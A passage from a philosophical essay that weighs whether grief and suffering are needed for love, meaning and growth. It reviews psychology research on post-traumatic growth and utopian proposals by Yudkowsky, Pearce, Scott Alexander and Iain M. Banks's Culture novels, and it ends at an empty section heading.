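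Suppose instead that a man takes the pill while his wife is dying. Within a minute, he goes from someone who would suffer terribly at her death to someone who wouldn't. If the pill works as Menand describes, he loves her as much as before and would still do anything to save her, so love doesn't require that he would suffer. But if he also stopped caring whether she lived, and no longer called the doctor, we would say that the pill had destroyed his love. Love seems to require that he would mind losing her, in the sense that he wants her to live and acts on that.

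His wife is also still alive and can have an opinion about the pill. If he takes it so that he can sit with her without breaking down, she may be grateful. If he takes it so that he can enjoy a cruise the week after her funeral, she has reason to be hurt, though we learn more about him from his plan to take the cruise than from his taking the pill.

Giving the pill to everyone from birth is a much bigger step. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Helen puts a similar drug in the wine, one that would stop a man weeping for a day even if he watched his brother being killed. In Practical Ethics' *Good Grief?*, the philosopher Roger Crisp asks what would happen if a drug permanently removed the tendency to grieve. He thinks that if it took away only the unpleasant feeling, Odysseus's son could perhaps still love his missing father, think fondly of him and search for him. One reader objected that people who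 had never grieved couldn't understand the suffering of others. Crisp replied that experiencing other kinds of pain might be enough.

The man at his wife's bedside already loved her when he took the pill, but a child who took it from birth would have to learn to love without being able to grieve. A toddler who cries when her mother leaves the room may be showing an early form of the attachment that later makes people grieve. A drug that prevented the crying might also prevent the attachment, and no society has tried it. That is a strong reason to be cautious about altering children, but it doesn't apply to an adult who wants relief after a death.

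### Could sorrow be enough?

People already accept that a mild feeling can be a proper response to a great loss. Ten years after her husband's death, a widow hears a song he liked and is sad for a few minutes. Her loss is as great as it was on the first day, but hardly anyone would say that she has failed to understand it. If sorrow had to be in proportion to the loss, only the Sub-resilient would be responding properly.

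She may even understand it better than she did at first. Cholbi notes that people in early grief can be so disoriented that they can't yet attend to the relationship they have lost. Because agony crowds out other thoughts, someone who feels sorrow without agony is more able to think about the person who died.

Whether sorrow without agony counts as grief is only a question of what to call it. Parkes's definition, quoted in Ministry Today (2016), may exclude it, since it describes grief as an "intense and painful pining". A more serious worry is that someone who reduced the pain might not know where to stop. *Grief and the Inconsolation of Philosophy* discusses how Derek Parfit consoled himself by remembering that the dead are no less real for not being real now, just as people in New Zealand are no less real for not being here. The paper warns that the more a philosophy consoles people, the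 more they risk losing important attachments.

Grief may also have to be at least somewhat unpleasant. On David Pearce's raised scale of moods, a man who heard of his daughter's death might drop from +25 to +12 and still feel better than anyone does today. He might act as lovingly as we do, but many people would find it wrong that he felt good at all. If they are right, that would be a reason to keep some pain, though far less than the pain of the 107 Danish relatives whose symptoms never eased.

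### Heartbreak without a death

Even if nobody died, people would still fall in love with someone who didn't love them back. Technology could satisfy almost all their other desires, but it couldn't resolve the wish to be loved back without altering somebody's mind. If a man secretly gave a woman a drug to make her love him, he would wrong her, and if he had hoped she would choose him, he still wouldn't have what he wanted. He could take a drug to stop loving her, but he might not want to.

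The claim that love requires the possibility of loss is stronger when the loss is rejection rather than death. A guarantee against rejection would restrict a couple's freedom, unless neither would ever want to leave, but a guarantee against death would not. Someone who wants another person to choose her freely has to accept that they might refuse, but she doesn't have to accept that a refusal will hurt for years.

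Doctors have already tried to shorten that kind of pain. In *Emotion and memory can't be safely separated*, the ethicist and physician Dominic Wilkinson describes a treatment in which patients take propranolol, a blood pressure drug, an hour before deliberately recalling a painful event. One woman said her husband's infidelity had felt like a monster clawing out her heart for more than a year. After three sessions, the feeling had faded into the background and she could get on with her life. Wilkinson says the evidence for the treatment is mixed, and he worries that weakening the emotion in a memory could alter the memory and change who people are. But this woman still knew what her husband had done, and she could decide with a clearer head whether to leave or forgive him.

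If people stopped dying, break-ups would probably become the usual way to lose someone. If every couple had a 1% chance of separating each year, about 61% of couples would still be together after fifty years, but fewer than 1% would last five hundred.

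## Does suffering in fact make people grow or find meaning?

Many people agree with Nietzsche's remark that what doesn't kill us makes us stronger. This is a causal claim, so psychologists can test it. Some have compared people who have suffered a lot with people who have suffered less. Others have followed the same people for months or years to see whether they change after something bad happens. Suffering looks more useful in the comparisons than in the follow-up studies.

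### Worry, poverty and a sense of meaning

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013), in *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, looked for factors linked to happiness but not to meaning, or the reverse. They gave three surveys to almost 400 American adults, according to Scientific American's *A Happy Life May Not Be a Meaningful Life*. Happiness and meaning mostly went together. A blog post that quotes the paper, *What does it take to have a happy and meaningful life?*, gives correlations of 0.63 and 0.70, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the two always rise and fall together. But Baumeister and colleagues found that people who reported more worry, stress and anxiety tended to be less happy and to find their lives more meaningful.

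This may be because people worry about what they care about. A woman who runs a small company lies awake over orders and wages. If she sold it and had nothing to do, she might sleep better but find her life emptier. Caring about the company would then explain both the worry and the meaning, and she might be able to worry less without finding her life less meaningful. Another result fits this explanation. Scientific American's *The Differences between Happiness and Meaning in Life* reports that finding life easy or difficult was related to happiness but not to meaning, although it also mentions a slight trend towards difficult lives being more meaningful. The British Psychological Society adds that the findings may apply only to North America, and that participants defined "happy" and "meaningful" for themselves. The researchers said the project "was intended to generate ideas".

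Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found a similar split when they compared countries, using Gallup surveys from 132 nations, in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014). People in rich nations were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor nations were more likely to find life meaningful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* adds that richer nations also had higher suicide rates.

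People in poorer countries find more meaning in life, but a pattern across countries need not hold within them, so this doesn't show that hardship gives individuals meaning. Oishi says in Psychologie Aktuell's *Residents of poorer nations find greater meaning in life* that Americans who are more satisfied with their lives also find more meaning in them, the opposite of the pattern across nations. Religion explains part of the difference between countries, even after allowing for education, family size and individualism. Oishi and Diener think religion helps people make sense of extreme hardship. If so, the meaning comes from religion, which comfortable people can also have.

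*Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) suggests another reason meaning might matter more to the poor. Wealthier people can buy extraordinary experiences and pay someone else to do their chores. People with less money have to rely more on inexpensive sources of happiness, such as close relationships and faith. On this account, poverty makes people depend on meaning for their happiness, but it doesn't necessarily make their lives more meaningful.

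### Is some adversity better than none?

In "Whatever Does Not Kill Us" (2010), Mark Seery and colleagues studied 2,398 Americans and counted the bad events each had been through. People with some adversity in their past had better mental health than both people with none and people with a great deal.

On a graph of distress against the number of bad events, this pattern is a U. Researchers can test for it by fitting the equation distress = *a* + *b* × events + *c* × events². If *c* is zero, the graph is a straight line. For example, if *a* is 10, *b* is −2 and *c* is 0.25, the distress score is 10 for someone with no bad events, 6 for someone with four, and 10 again for someone with eight. If the squared term doesn't improve the equation's fit, the data provide no evidence of a U.

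*Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* (Mc Gee, Höltge and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual explanation for the U, which psychologists call the steeling effect. Moderate adversity gives people practice at coping, whereas an easy life gives them none and extreme adversity overwhelms them. Several studies besides Seery's have found the curve, but Mc Gee and colleagues did not. They surveyed 238 older Swiss adults about childhood trauma, recent stress, and their "sense of coherence", an ability to balance good and bad experiences that people supposedly develop by overcoming difficulties. People who had faced moderate adversity didn't tend to have more of this ability. Those who had been neglected as children tended to have less of it, which partly explained their poorer mental health.

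A much larger study also found no curve. Hofgaard, Nes and Røysamb (2021), in *Introducing two types of psychological resilience*, asked 1,987 Norwegian twins, aged 56 to 71, about adversity over their whole lives. The more bad events people reported, the more anxious and depressed they were (a correlation of 0.33) and the less satisfied with life (−0.31). A curved line fit the results no better than a straight one. By these correlations, adversity accounted for only about a tenth of the differences between people, so plenty of people with hard lives were doing well. Comparisons between twins suggested that a sense of meaning may help people cope with adversity. If so, people who come through hardship well could tend to have more meaning in their lives even if hardship never gave anyone meaning.

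The evidence for the U-shaped pattern is mixed, and where it does appear, the people who have had little adversity may be unusual in other ways. For example, a man of sixty who has never lost anyone close to him may have had few people to lose. If he is unhappy, loneliness is probably a bigger cause than the absence of loss.

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* (2018), Justin Hulbert and Michael Anderson tested one skill that adversity might teach, the ability to suppress memories. Students memorised pairs of words such as "trunk" and "corpse". When the first word of a pair appeared in green, they had to say the second. When it appeared in red, they had to keep the second word out of their minds, in some cases sixteen times. Across two experiments, students who reported more trauma did worse on a surprise memory test of the words they had suppressed, including neutral ones like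 "violin". The first experiment had only 48 students.

Perhaps these students had become good at suppressing memories through practice, because they had so many they wanted to avoid. But people with lasting post-traumatic stress disorder tend to be worse at this task. Some of the people most affected by trauma may never have reached university, so good suppressors would be over-represented among students with traumatic pasts. The skill is also mainly useful to people who have something terrible to forget. Resilience, insofar as it means being ready for the next disaster, is likewise mainly useful to people who will face one. Similarly, countries stopped vaccinating everyone against smallpox once the disease was gone, although the vaccine still worked.

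### What people say about their own growth

In 1996 the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun introduced the term "posttraumatic growth" for the benefits that people report after a trauma. In their questionnaire, the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, people rate how much they have changed as a result of what happened to them in five areas: relationships, new possibilities, personal strength, spirituality and appreciation of life. According to *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018), between 58% and 83% of people say they have grown.

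A Swedish study of young adults who had lost a parent to cancer shows how hard such answers are to interpret. *Young people show posttraumatic growth after losing a parent* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes the study, in which Tina Lundberg and colleagues gave the questionnaire to people aged 16 to 28 shortly before they joined a bereavement support group, and again six months after the group ended. All 55 people who answered both times reported growth, especially in how much they appreciated life. Those who reported more growth also tended to be more satisfied with their lives and less depressed.

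Both questionnaires came after the death, so nobody knows how much these people had appreciated life before it. Imagine one of them, a woman of twenty, deciding whether her father's death has brought her closer to other people. She has to do four things:

1. Judge how close she is to people now.
2. Remember how close she was to them before he died.
3. Estimate the difference.
4. Work out how much of the difference is due to his death, and how much to leaving home or simply getting older.

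People are not very good at judging how much they have grown. Mangelsdorf and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Patricia Frazier's team, which measured people before and after a trauma and also asked them how much they had grown. Their answers matched the measured change only for spirituality, and they tended to overestimate how much they had changed. Some may have been comforting themselves. A grieving daughter has good reason to want to believe that something worthwhile came from her father's death, and the belief may help her even if it is false.

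The questionnaire also can't record harm. Scores run from 0 to 105, so a person who has become bitter and withdrawn gets the same score, zero, as a person who hasn't changed. In *Posttraumatic growth in parents long after their child's death from cancer*, Swiss parents whose child had died scored 63.2 on average, while parents whose child had survived cancer scored 51.4. The bereaved parents may have changed more, but this questionnaire alone can't show that they changed for the better overall. High scores don't reliably indicate resilience either. *Posttraumatic growth and resilience among survivors of cancer in young adulthood* tested 131 Swiss adults who had survived cancer and found no significant link between the growth they reported and their resilience on a separate test.

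Still, some people who say that a loss has changed them are surely right. But their testimony, like that of people who are glad a misfortune happened, can't show whether they would have been worse off without it. *Fixing the Growth Illusion*, a review of this research, describes the idea of strength from adversity as attractive but lacking robust evidence.

### Measuring people before and after

A better method is to ask people how they are doing now and ask them the same questions again later. Researchers who start before the event can also tell growth from recovery. Mangelsdorf and colleagues give the example of a father who withdraws from his partner and friends after his only child dies of leukaemia. If he rebuilds those relationships until they are as good as they were before his child fell ill, he has recovered. He has grown only if they become better than that.

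Mangelsdorf and colleagues combined the results of 122 studies, with 98,436 participants, that measured people repeatedly and didn't rely on their opinions about how much they had changed. Unlike earlier reviewers, they also included happy events, such as marrying or finding a job, to see whether these helped people grow as much as illness and bereavement did. About half of the studies started before the event.

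| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Change over time | Bad events compared with good ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 38 | Worse at first, then better than before | Some signs of more growth after bad events |
| Self-esteem | 61 | Rose gradually | No clear difference |
| Mastery, the sense of being able to manage one's life | 9 | Fell at first after bad events, then rose | More growth after good events |
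| Meaning in life | 22 | No significant change | Only one study of a good event |
| Spirituality | 24 | No significant change | No studies of good events |

People did improve in some respects after bad events, but they also improved after good ones, and the events may not have caused the improvement. Twenty-five of the studies had a control group who hadn't been through the event. People who had been through a bad event changed less favourably than the control groups by an average of 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Of the 30 statistical tests available for good and bad events together, 23 found no significant difference.

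The best evidence that suffering helps people grow concerns their relationships, which in the studies with control groups mostly improved more after bad events and less after good ones. That is plausible, because friends and relatives often give extra support to someone who is ill. But the good events included having a baby, which often puts a strain on marriages, and this may explain part of the difference. Two studies of maltreated children also found that their relationships improved faster than other children's. In one, the maltreated children had still been worse off than their peers four years after the maltreatment, so they may have been catching up.

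The review found no evidence that suffering adds meaning, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Only nine of the 22 studies had measured people's sense of meaning before the event, and the one good event was starting a job, so the review could hardly compare suffering with joy. The researchers also stopped searching for studies in December 2014.

### Newer studies that followed people over time

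In *Examining Associations between Major Negative Life Events, Changes in Weekly Reports*, Jayawickreme, Blackie and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by sending 1,247 adults, mostly in the United States, a short survey almost every week for a year. Participants reported whether any of sixteen misfortunes, such as a friend's death or the loss of a job, had happened to them that week. They also rated five statements about themselves, such as "Today, I felt appreciative," from 1 to 5. Nearly half reported at least one misfortune during the year.

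After the first misfortune, people's overall ratings stayed the same, but they felt slightly less capable, by about 0.06 points. Their sense of closeness to others had been falling by about 0.002 points a week and held roughly steady afterward.

A different analysis of the same data gave more support to the idea that suffering leads to growth. It compared people with one another over the whole year, and those who had more misfortunes showed a more upward trend in their ratings. People with an upward trend also tended to gain in general well-being. Jayawickreme and colleagues suggest that growth may come slowly, once people have dealt with the immediate crisis. But the number of misfortunes didn't by itself predict any change in well-being. And people who rated their misfortunes as more negative showed no more growth than others, which is not what we'd expect if suffering produced growth.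 Only 658 people completed the final survey, and many of the misfortunes fell short of trauma.

People also often expect suffering to make them wiser. Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues (2021), in *None the wiser*, asked 499 people four times over a year to describe the worst thing that had happened to them recently and how they had reasoned about it. The researchers defined wise reasoning as admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's views and looking for compromise. They found little sign that people became wiser, whatever kind of adversity they described, and some sign that people became less wise about health problems. When people wrote about conflicts with others, those who relived the event through their own eyes reasoned less wisely over time, while those who mentally stepped back from it stayed about as wise as before.

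Anna Dorfman points out two limits of her team's study in *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022). The team didn't know how wise the participants were before the study began, and a year may be too short for wisdom to grow. Novelists and religious teachers who connect suffering with wisdom usually have a lifetime in mind.

*Childhood adversities and home atmosphere as determinants of resilience in old age* (Siltanen, Pynnönen and colleagues, 2025) used 17 years of data on 1,176 people born in Helsinki between 1934 and 1944. When they were about 61, participants reported childhood adversities such as poverty, bullying or a parent's drinking. Archives recorded which of them had gone abroad without their parents during the Second World War. In their seventies, most participants described the most stressful event of the past five years and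 how they had coped with it.

Participants who had harder childhoods coped slightly worse. The third who coped best averaged 1.6 kinds of childhood adversity, and the third who coped worst averaged 2.0. Depression in late middle age accounted for the connection. People who were depressed at 61 may have remembered their childhoods as worse than they were, which would exaggerate the harm. Even so, there is no sign that hardship had prepared these people to cope better in old age.

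### Trauma and hardship that people choose

Children who seem unharmed by adversity may still have problems as adults. In 2023 the *American Journal of Psychiatry* published a long-term study by William Copeland and colleagues of children who had experienced poverty, maltreatment or bullying without developing psychiatric symptoms. As adults, they did about as well socially as people who had been spared such adversity, and they had no more trouble with crime or drugs. But they were more likely to have emotional disorders, and their health, finances and education tended to be worse.

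The accompanying editorial, *Resilience Isn't Found in Trauma*, says that this study and others contradict the popular belief that people need adversity to mature. It cites research that followed people over time and found no change, or a decline, in qualities such as gratitude, compassion and self-control after adversity. It suggests that the belief survives because people use "adversity" for both child abuse and a difficult exam, when only experiences like the exam may do any good.

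The editorial therefore separates unchosen trauma, such as maltreatment or growing up poor, from challenges that people take on willingly, such as training for a marathon or taking a hard maths class. Chosen challenges may fall in a "sweet spot" between comfort and trauma, and some evidence suggests that they help people mature. Studies have linked desirable changes in personality to preparing for the Abitur, the German exam that qualifies pupils for university, and to putting effort into challenging homework.

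This distinction is useful, but trauma is both much worse than marathon training and unchosen, and either difference could be the important one. A compulsory maths exam is mild but unchosen, while a volunteer medic in a war chooses work that may traumatise her. Researchers would have to study cases like these to find out whether people benefit from a challenge because it is bearable, because they chose it, or for both reasons.

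The editorial attributes the benefits to "relatively modest self-imposed suffering", but its best examples are of difficulty rather than suffering. A pupil who enjoys preparing for an exam may mature as much as one who hates it, just as people in the effort experiments could find a Sudoku meaningful without suffering over it. Pupils who work hard at their homework may also have been maturing already. The editorial leaves the question open and calls for research into whether mild distress or self-imposed hardship helps. If it does, people who want to grow could seek it out, and nobody would need to leave children in abusive homes to make them stronger.

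### Everyone in these studies has lived with pain

Psychologists can compare people who have lost a parent with people who haven't, but they can't compare either group with people who grew up in a world without suffering. Mangelsdorf and colleagues warn that members of a control group may have gone through a divorce or lost a job during the study without anyone recording it. Even the luckiest participants have presumably had toothaches and disappointments and seen other people suffer.

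This limits what we can learn from the studies about abolishing suffering. People who eat three oranges a day may be no healthier than people who eat one, but they still need vitamin C. Similarly, the research suggests that more suffering seldom helps people who have already had some, but people might still need a little. Jo Cameron's case suggests that a very small amount would be enough.

The studies also report averages, which can hide large differences between people. If a serious illness makes one person kinder and another bitter, the average may not change. Jayawickreme and colleagues suggest that people with more support from others may be the ones who grow. Nobody can yet reliably predict who will grow, so anyone who allowed suffering for the sake of growth would risk letting some people suffer without growing.

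Questionnaires also don't measure everything that philosophers mean by "meaning". On Wolf's account, a nurse who works through an epidemic may be living a more meaningful life than usual, even if she is too exhausted to feel it. The studies wouldn't detect this. As in Wolf's own examples, though, the discomfort wouldn't be the source of the meaning.

Finally, the people who suffer most are often missing from the results. In the studies of cancer and other life-threatening illnesses that Mangelsdorf and colleagues reviewed, participants most often dropped out because they had become much sicker or died. Suppose 100 patients rate how meaningful their lives are, and over the next year 80 gain half a point while the other 20 lose three points. The average change is a loss of 0.2 points. If the 20 are too ill to answer the second questionnaire, the researchers will see only the 80 and report a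 gain of half a point. This bias makes growth look more common than it is, yet the studies that measured people before and after mostly found little of it.

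## Can there be real stakes without agony?

If severe suffering seldom does people any good, there is little reason to keep it. But anyone able to abolish it would still have to decide what to do about broken legs, break-ups and lost matches. Yudkowsky would end only the pain that destroys people, while David Pearce would end all pain. Other writers imagine worlds where only volunteers face hardship, or where danger remains but people can come back from the dead. These ideas differ in how much agony they would prevent and in how much they would leave people to win and lose.

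### Broken legs, but no broken people

In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky's path of courage leads to a world that could contain "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". It would still hurt to put your finger in a fire, to realise that you had put a friend's finger there, or to break up with a lover. He would get rid of torture, starvation, AIDS and the sexual abuse of children. He also wants nobody to be so worn down by weariness and petty inconvenience that they think of suicide.

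He would also make people more resilient. He suspects we fear pain partly because ordinary life already uses up so much of our strength. A man who has slept badly for a year and is behind on his rent may fall apart when his girlfriend leaves him. With enough rest and some savings, he might be just as heartbroken and still recover.

Yudkowsky stops there mainly out of caution. He thinks of human nature as a balance of conflicting parts, and he doesn't know how many could be removed before the rest collapsed into something much simpler that only pursued pleasure. That is a good reason to make changes slowly and keep them reversible, but a weaker reason to stop forever, because people could learn more about how the parts fit together. He also wonders whether he prefers this path only because it is the smaller change and he is afraid of the larger one.

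The limit is also hard to draw. One reader told Yudkowsky that pain was either all tolerable or all intolerable, and that he had better define his terms. If the aim is only to prevent lasting damage, the path of courage would permit the pain of a kidney stone, which can be agony for hours and leave no trace. But Yudkowsky also talks of removing the intolerable parts of pain, which would include that pain. This seems the better rule, since the agony of a kidney stone doesn't add to what is at stake in anyone's life. Petty inconvenience, by contrast, can destroy someone over years without being agony on any single day.

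Yudkowsky doubts that people would stop where he does. A child who had never known cancer or slavery wouldn't feel that the world had already changed enough. She might see heartbreak as we see AIDS and want to cure it. He doesn't know whether there would then be any point in delaying the last step. Her wish to go further wouldn't prove her right, since she might not understand what she was giving up. But we are no better placed to judge, because our sense of how much pain is normal comes from the world we happened to grow up in.

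People might also abandon the path of courage one pain at a time. In the story *my favorite depiction of utopia*, a man arrives in a new world with a knee that has hurt for three decades, since he was a boy. A helper offers to take the pain away, he agrees, and it stops at once. Hardly anyone would refuse. If people got the same offer for every headache and then for every heartbreak, the path of courage would last only as long as they kept refusing or somebody prevented the offers. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether anyone should prevent them.

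### Ending all suffering without forcing anyone

Pearce would let the helper make all those offers, since he expects gradients of bliss to serve the functions that pain serves now. He compares his critics to people who once opposed painless childbirth. Philosophy Now gives the example of Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics who considered labour pains a desirable sign of the life force. In 1847 a New York medical journal printed the view that pain was vital to surgery. Pearce suggests that our belief that we need emotional pain may one day sound as quaint.

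The comparison with labour pain shows that experts can mistake a familiar pain for a necessary one. But labour pain, unlike grief, isn't a response to something bad. So someone could welcome anaesthetics during labour and still think it right to be sad at a funeral.

In *The Other Side of Happiness*, the psychologist Brock Bastian (2018) complains that people who try to maximise pleasure and reduce pain rarely consider what complete success would mean. Pearce has at least considered it. For example, some critics say that he can't abolish suffering without forcing happiness on people who would rather keep their capacity for misery. He replies in HedWeb's *Objections* that he recommends ending all involuntary suffering, and predicts that all suffering will end because people will eventually stop choosing it.

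In practice, Pearce's policy is close to one under which only volunteers face hardship. Anyone who disagrees with him about the future can wait and see how many people volunteer. His disagreement with Yudkowsky may be more fundamental. Pearce would grant the wish of a woman who never wants to feel heartbreak again. Someone who follows the path of courage as a personal choice could do the same, but someone who wanted that path to be a rule for everybody would have to refuse her.

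### Six misfortunes in four worlds

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander extends Bostrom's idea of unprotected zones for volunteers to include farming villages where people go hungry if the corn fails, and an archipelago of places with different amounts of hardship. He also imagines people entering a simulation and living as Napoleon for a century, with little or no memory of who they were before.

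Iain M. Banks's novel *Look to Windward* (2000) describes a world where most losses are reversible. It belongs to a series about the Culture, a rich and peaceful society run by superintelligent AIs called Minds. A fan's forum post, *A back-up copy of yourself*, lists sports the Culture's citizens enjoy, including rafting on rivers of lava, caving in glaciers and fencing with naked blades. The Mind that looks after their world can snatch them out of danger in an instant, and if they die anyway, they can wake up in a new body with a stored copy of their mind.

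The table compares what would happen in each world. It assumes that the path of courage and full abolition would both change what people feel, but that some losses would still be possible.

| Misfortune | Path of courage | Full abolition | Hardship for volunteers only | Reversible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | Nobody suffers it | A captive could lose her freedom but wouldn't suffer | Nobody suffers it unwillingly, and it is doubtful that anyone could validly agree to it | A new body doesn't undo the agony |
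| A child's death | Disease and hunger no longer cause it. After an accident, parents grieve but recover | Parents lose the child but feel only less happy | It should never happen, because a child can't volunteer | The child comes back, unless nobody stored a copy |
| A broken leg | It hurts, then heals | It feels less good than a sound leg | It happens only to people who accept the risk | It hurts until doctors replace the leg |
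| A break-up | It hurts but ruins nobody | Both people are less happy for a while | It is hard to confine to volunteers | A stored copy can't make anyone love you again |
| A lost match | The loser is disappointed | The loser is less pleased than the winner | It happens to anyone who agrees to play | The players can have a rematch, but the result stands |
| A failed life's work | It hurts, and the person can start again | The work still fails, without misery | It happens to people who choose work that can fail | There is time to try again, perhaps without success |

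Under full abolition, people could still lose nearly everything they could lose on the path of courage. A woman's life's work could fail, and her lover could leave. If having stakes means caring about an uncertain outcome, Pearce's world has plenty of them, and Yudkowsky's differs mainly in how the losses feel. Storing people's minds changes what can happen to them, so it removes some stakes that Pearce would leave in place.

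A society could also combine these ideas by abolishing agony for everyone and storing copies of people's minds, while still letting adults climb without a copy. The break-up is the hardest misfortune to limit to volunteers, because one partner can cause it by choosing to leave. Nobody can sensibly love someone only inside a danger zone, though people could avoid the pain by never falling in love, or dull it by taking something.

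### Does a way out drain the stakes?

A way out reduces the stakes only to the extent that it returns what the person would otherwise have lost. A chess player can resign at any time, but the game still matters to her because resigning means losing. A student who has spent six years on a doctorate is free to leave, but she won't get those years back.

*Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review of the novel, describes conversations in which two alien visitors, Ziller and Kabe, wonder whether it is cheating to seek out danger with a stored copy of oneself, and whether it is childish to risk a pointless death without one. They also ask whether rafting on real lava is any different from doing it in a simulation, when the Mind could rescue the rafters at any moment.

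The answer depends partly on when a rafter last stored a copy of herself. If she did it this morning, she risks losing only the hours since then. If she did it ten years ago and has a nine-year-old daughter, she might wake up with no memory of the child. It also depends on whether the person who wakes up would really be her. If not, she dies in the lava, and someone else with her memories goes home to her family, which spares them some of their grief.

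People whose minds are backed up could suffer agony with little at stake, the reverse of what most defenders of danger want. A rafter who falls into lava may burn horribly before she dies, but she will lose only a morning's memories. Banks avoids this problem by letting the Culture's citizens switch off pain.

According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, citizens of the Culture can also tell the Minds to leave them alone, and the Minds seem to obey, at least temporarily. But a citizen who goes rafting and knows how much the Minds care about her may suspect that one would save her anyway. Because the Minds are so powerful, they could convince her that the danger is real only if they were known to let people die.

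Much of the novel's feeling comes from deaths that nobody can reverse. Quilan, a soldier from another species, lost his wife in a civil war. She died too suddenly for anyone to record her mind. Quilan wants to die too, and argues with counsellors and superiors about whether clinging to his grief is selfish. The Mind that runs the world he visits is mourning its twin, which died in an earlier war. At the end, he and the Mind choose oblivion together.

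The review credits this story of grief as the main reason the novel works better than some others in the series. Banks, like many writers, seems to have needed a permanent loss to make a safe world moving. But Quilan would have done anything to give his wife the protection that the lava rafters take for granted, so his grief is an even better reason to store copies of people's minds than it is to read the book.

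### When a volunteer begs for rescue

Alexander's climber, who falls into a crevasse in a zone without protection and begs for help, is a harder case than a chess player who resigns. Alexander suggests that she might agree on a safe word before she sets out, so that she can scream without ending the climb by accident. But if the safe word always brings a rescuer, she will almost certainly say it when she is about to die, so she is in danger only if she can't speak. If nobody will come whatever she says, the danger is real, but somebody has to ignore her when she begs for help.

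Defenders of a binding agreement could point to Odysseus. He wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him however much he pleaded. Surgeons before anaesthesia also kept operating while their patients begged them to stop. But Odysseus and the patients made those agreements in order to survive, and could be grateful afterwards. The climber's agreement could kill her, and then she could never be glad that her rescuers kept it.

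Her change of mind would also be predictable. Suppose 100,000 people enter the zone each year, one in a thousand falls into a crevasse, and nine out of ten of those who fall call for help. The organisers would open the zone knowing that they would let about 90 people a year die who had called for help.

Climbers today die because rescuers can't reach them in time, and a rescue team doesn't stay at home because a climber accepted the risk. The danger now comes from distance and bad weather, but a solved world would have to create it by refusing rescue. The organisers could put the zone too far away for any rescuer to arrive in time. Nobody would then have to hear the climber's pleas, but the organisers would still have chosen the distance.

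The stakes can stay serious even if she can be rescued. A rescued climber could lose the right to attempt that mountain again, which would be a heavy loss if she had prepared for twenty years. Some climbers would object that only the risk of death makes the climb serious. For them, a safe word could bring an anaesthetic instead of a rescuer, which would end the agony but leave the mortal danger. If the climber had accepted death and found only the pain unbearable, the anaesthetic would respect both her original choice and her plea. But if she had changed her mind about dying, it wouldn't be enough, and it is hard to see what could justify refusing to save her.

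### Can someone consent and then forget?

Living as Napoleon solves one problem with exits, because someone who has forgotten that he can leave will take his life as seriously as Napoleon did, but he also can't ask to leave. Alexander's volunteer might enter cheerfully and then spend decades in a life he would beg to leave if he knew he could.

Patients under a general anaesthetic can't withdraw their consent either. We accept this because the operation is short, other people watch over them, and they don't suffer. The simulated Napoleon may suffer for years, and without the volunteer's memories he has none of the volunteer's reasons for agreeing. In some ways the volunteer is choosing for another person. That seems acceptable for an unpleasant afternoon, but much less so for a lifetime that includes exile and a painful last illness.

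One remedy is to agree on a limit in advance. Someone outside the simulation could watch and end it, or change the story, before Napoleon's suffering became agony. He wouldn't know about the limit, so he would take his decisions just as seriously, like the climber who forgets her safety net.

If the volunteer gets his memories back, he may have reason to be ashamed of how he lived in the simulation. Alexander imagines someone who forgets modern life, enters a simulation of nineteenth-century America, and wakes to learn that he owned slaves and never questioned it. So a simulated life could have real moral stakes for the person who chose it, even if nobody in it could be physically hurt.

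But that assumes the slaves weren't conscious. Alexander notes that Napoleon's France was full of starving peasants, prisoners and smallpox victims, and almost nobody would volunteer to be one of them. If the simulated people are conscious, they suffer without having agreed to it, and if they aren't, Napoleon loves a Josephine who feels nothing for him. Volunteers could play every part, but hundreds of thousands of them would have to freeze on the retreat from Moscow. Alexander instead proposes an improved history, in which a Napoleon who hates the cold could invade Cancún instead of Russia.

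According to Strange Horizons, some societies in *Surface Detail*, another of Banks's Culture novels, send the recorded minds of the dead to virtual hells, and two characters break into one to gather testimony against it. Their evidence matters because the victims feel what happens to them, even though nothing physical touches them.

Forgotten consent could also excuse almost anything. If people can agree to suffer and then forget agreeing, a tyrant could tell starving villagers that they had volunteered, and they couldn't prove otherwise. Anyone who relied on such consent would need records that others could check, and when in doubt should assume that the person in pain never agreed.

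### Children and bystanders

Children born in a danger zone haven't chosen to live there. Alexander's farmers might want their families with them, and the Amish he has in mind do raise their children in the community, baptising them only when they are old enough to choose. But a child in a danger zone could starve before she is old enough to consent to that risk.

The zone could protect children and still let adults take risks. If the harvest failed, the parents would go hungry but their daughter would still eat. This would lower the stakes for the parents, whose greatest fear in a famine would be for her. A father who complained that his farming had lost its seriousness would be asking for his daughter's life to depend on the harvest, and he has no right to risk her life.

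Children raised in a world without pain haven't chosen it either, and they might grow up unable to understand what their grandparents valued. But they could still visit a harder place as adults if the change to their minds was reversible, whereas a child raised in a hard place might die before being able to choose a gentler one.

A volunteer's risks also affect people who stay at home. If a climber dies in the zone, her husband grieves, though he never entered it. That isn't enough to forbid her to climb, because people would have very little freedom if they could never do anything that might cause grief. But it is a reason for her to store a copy of her mind, or to hear her husband's view before she decides not to.

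In a much larger example from Banks, the Culture manipulated politics in Quilan's society to weaken its cruel caste system, and started a civil war that killed five billion people. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* interprets the Culture's meddling as entertainment for citizens who are otherwise short of meaning, much like their dangerous sports. The interpretation is a little harsh, since the caste system did need to go and most of the Culture's interventions succeed. Still, people who are too safe at home might look for stakes abroad, and the risks would fall on strangers. Zones for volunteers would at least give them another place to find those stakes.

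### The aliens who offer to end pain

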